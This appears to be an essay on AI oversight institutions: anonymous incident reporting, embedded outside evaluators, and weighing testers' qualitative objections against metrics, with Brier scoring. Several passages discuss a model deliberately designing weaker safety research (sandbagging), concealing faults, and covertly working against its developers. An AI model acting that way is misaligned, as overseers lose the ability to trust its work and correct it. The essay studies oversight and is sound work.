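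The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded by setting up the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA, which has no power to punish them, has run the system since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and others involved in flying can report. NASA removes their names, and the FAA can't use a report to punish its author unless it concerns an accident or a crime. Someone who breaks a rule and reports it within ten days can also usually avoid a fine or suspension, provided the violation wasn't deliberate and the FAA hasn't found them in violation in the previous five years.

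The reports reveal hazards that accident records can miss. For example, NASA's analysts found that crews often confused clearances to 10,000 and 11,000 feet, which sounded alike when controllers read out the digits. One such mistake may not cause a crash, but the pattern is clear across many reports. Nobody can say with much confidence how many crashes the system has prevented, because training, aircraft and air traffic control improved over the same period.

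The number of reports also doesn't measure how often things go wrong. Suppose 1,000 near misses happen in one year and pilots report 10% of them. The next year there are 600, but pilots trust the system more and report 30%. Reports rise from 100 to 180 even though flying has become safer. If AI companies had a similar system, one company might have the most reports because its staff are the most honest.

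Some AI companies encourage internal reports, but the protection is weaker. Researchers who use OpenAI's disclosure scheme report to senior staff at the company whose model misbehaved. The September guidelines would let employees request the original transcripts during an investigation and would have the company publish its findings. Both measures would make it harder to hide a case, but they aren't a substitute for an independent body that receives reports.

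Such a body could prevent disputes like the one in October, when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The company accuses them of passing on sensitive information, some of it to an outside review group, without following proper procedures, according to Mediafax's *Cercetători concediați de OpenAI denunță riscurile legate de inteligența artificială*. The researchers believe that OpenAI fired them for safety advocacy and that its stated reasons were a pretext, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. OpenAI denies that it fired anyone for raising concerns and cites a further breach of trust. Outsiders can't settle who is right. With a recognised independent channel, employees would know in advance which disclosures were safe to make, and a company would find it harder to use a breach of procedure as an excuse to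 fire them.

### Evaluators with a desk inside

Anthropic committed in September to giving outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. By mid-October, six METR employees had Anthropic laptops, office space and access to internal systems. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic encourages staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues, and compares the arrangement to the inspectors regulators place in large banks. But those inspectors work for the government, whereas AI companies choose their own evaluators.

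OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. The terms vary a good deal:

| Evaluator | Subject | Access | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | Similar to Anthropic's own risk assessors, but without customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto findings |
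| SecureBio at Anthropic | The part of a risk report on chemical and biological weapons | Limited | Anthropic must approve publication |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months, with limits on which staff they can speak to | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential material, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
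| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality and coverage of alignment tests | Six weeks with selected models, data and researchers | Transluce can't publish results about models used only internally |

The details of Anthropic's agreements come mainly from *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report published by CNA. Reuters had reported earlier that Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. OpenAI's terms come from Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, which welcomes OpenAI's four projects but argues that they fall well short of Altman's pledge. None of the projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules.

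Access to staff matters most for problems that have no metric, because employees may know of concerns that aren't written down. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that staff "help you find your blind spots". She complained that the assessors can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve the company before any substantive conversation. Apollo can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can tell readers when OpenAI declines to confirm something, and it will list the questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards for this work yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other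 employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Good access won't be enough if evaluators lack methods. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, on the lack of good ways to understand what groups of agents are doing. (The magazine's publisher has sued OpenAI.) Greenblatt and his colleagues also had only six days on site. Long placements should give evaluators more time, but it is too early to know whether they will uncover misalignment that the companies would have missed.

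### Two testers object

Suppose a company is about to release a model that customers will use for research, including AI safety research. Every test score is good, but two experienced testers think the model designs worse safety experiments than it could, and nobody has a metric for this.

The company should give the testers' objections more weight if they formed them independently. With the invented numbers from the GPT-4o example, one tester's objection triples the odds of a serious fault, which raises its probability from 10% to 25%. A second, independent objection triples the odds again, to a probability of 50%. If the second tester only agreed after hearing the first, the probability might still be close to 25%. The company should therefore collect testers' opinions before they talk to each other.

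Suppose a two-week investigation would have an even chance of finding the fault if there is one. If the probability of a fault is 50%, the delay is worthwhile when releasing a faulty model would do more than four times as much harm as waiting. If the probability is 25%, the harm would have to be more than eight times as great. The company can make this comparison without measuring how well the model designs experiments, but it needs a rough idea of how much harm a fault would do.

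Each remedy would require a different next step:

| Remedy | What happens next | Who bears the cost if the testers are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Statement of blind spots | The company warns customers that it hasn't tested for deliberately weak safety research | Customers who avoid a safe use, and the company's sales team |
| Safety case | A colleague writes up the objection and the release team answers it | The release team, which loses a few days |
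| Veto | A senior reviewer stops the release or lets it proceed and explains why | The company and waiting customers, and the reviewer's reputation |
| Reserved search | Staff ask outside scientists to compare the model's designs with human ones | Other open-ended searches, which have to wait |
| Protected reporting | The testers inform an independent body, which looks for similar reports from other companies | The body's staff, who investigate a harmless oddity |
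| Embedded evaluators | Evaluators interview the testers in private and publish what they can establish | The evaluators, and a company that may face unfair suspicion |

The remedies work better together. Without a veto, the model might be released before the search is finished, and if there is no search, it could stay on hold while nobody tries to learn more. Protected reporting is too slow to affect the decision on this launch, but other companies could learn from the reports what to look for.

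### The case for sticking to numbers

One possible criticism of these remedies concerns the accused model's developers, who can respond to a failed test by fixing the model and retesting it, but can't easily rebut a suspicion that it is holding back. Good designs might have been better, and bad ones might reflect a lack of ability. If objectors never have to say what would change their minds, they can delay a release indefinitely.

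Some worries also apply to every release. David Robinson, who oversaw safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's launches, resigned in October and argued that "the time for trial and error is over", according to The Business Times' *‘Time for trial and error is over’*. He wants safeguards more like those in nuclear power and aviation. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. Robinson may be right about the industry, but a reviewer who shared his view could sincerely object to one model after another, and their objections would be little help in judging which model was worse.

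Judgement can also conceal bad motives. A reviewer can call a rival team's project worrying and a friend's project acceptable. An executive who wants to meet a launch date can announce that senior experts are comfortable with the model, and outsiders can't tell whether the experts were pressured to agree. The engineers Porter describes had to defend their projects with calculations because outsiders wouldn't accept expert assurances of this kind.

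Numbers make it easier for outsiders to hold a company to account. If a company claims that its model refuses 98.7% of harmful requests, a journalist or a rival laboratory can repeat the test. If the company promises to keep the rate above 98%, a regulator can tell when it breaks the promise. It is far harder to show that a company has broken a promise to take experts' concerns seriously. A company could even welcome qualitative rules because they leave it free to do what it likes. Mistaken objections also do harm, since customers wait for a useful product and staff may ignore the next warning.

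### Reasons, deadlines and scores for judgement

This is a strong case against unexplained judgement, but a weaker one against judgement that leaves a record. OpenAI's dissent report partly provides such a record because the training team has to reply. A company could also ask objectors to write down what they suspect, why, and what result would reduce their concern, and require equally specific reasons from anyone who overrules them. Favouritism would still be possible, but an auditor could check for it by comparing how the same reviewer had treated similar cases.

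A deadline deals with objections that never end. In the case of the two testers, the company could wait two weeks and then require a named executive to release the model, restrict its use or extend the delay for a stated reason. If the model goes out automatically when the executive does nothing, people who want to release it can just wait, whereas if the delay continues, they have to address the objection.

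Companies can also check later whether people's judgements were any good. Before each release, a tester states the probability that a serious fault will come to light within six months. Her Brier score is the average of

(stated probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if a fault appears and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose two of ten releases turn out to be faulty. A tester who said 90% every time scores 0.65, and one who said 20% every time scores 0.16. A tester who said 60% for the two faulty releases and 15% for the others scores about 0.05. Someone who objects to everything would therefore soon look much less useful than someone whose unease distinguishes good models from bad ones.

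Outsiders must also be able to check numbers before using them to hold a company accountable. They can't verify OpenAI's perplexity values, for example, and InfoCom reports that the company's proposal for perplexity limits does not specify how anyone would enforce them. An evaluator who can read the dissent report, interview its author and publish the conclusions may give the public a better check on a company than an unverifiable figure does.

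However, scoring can't always establish whether an objection was right. If the company never releases a model, it won't get evidence from users, although it can keep testing the model internally. If a fault is so well hidden that nobody finds it within six months, the scoring rule counts a correct warning as a mistake. The testers who suspected second-rate experiments could then lose influence because the model was good at concealing what it did.

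One partial answer is to score the testers on predictions that can be checked sooner. For example, they could predict how outside scientists will rate the model's experiment designs compared with those of human researchers. The company would then mix 50 designs from each and ask the scientists to rate them without knowing which are which. If the scientists rated the model's designs lower, as the testers had predicted, the company would have better reason to trust the testers, though it still wouldn't know whether the model had done worse on purpose.
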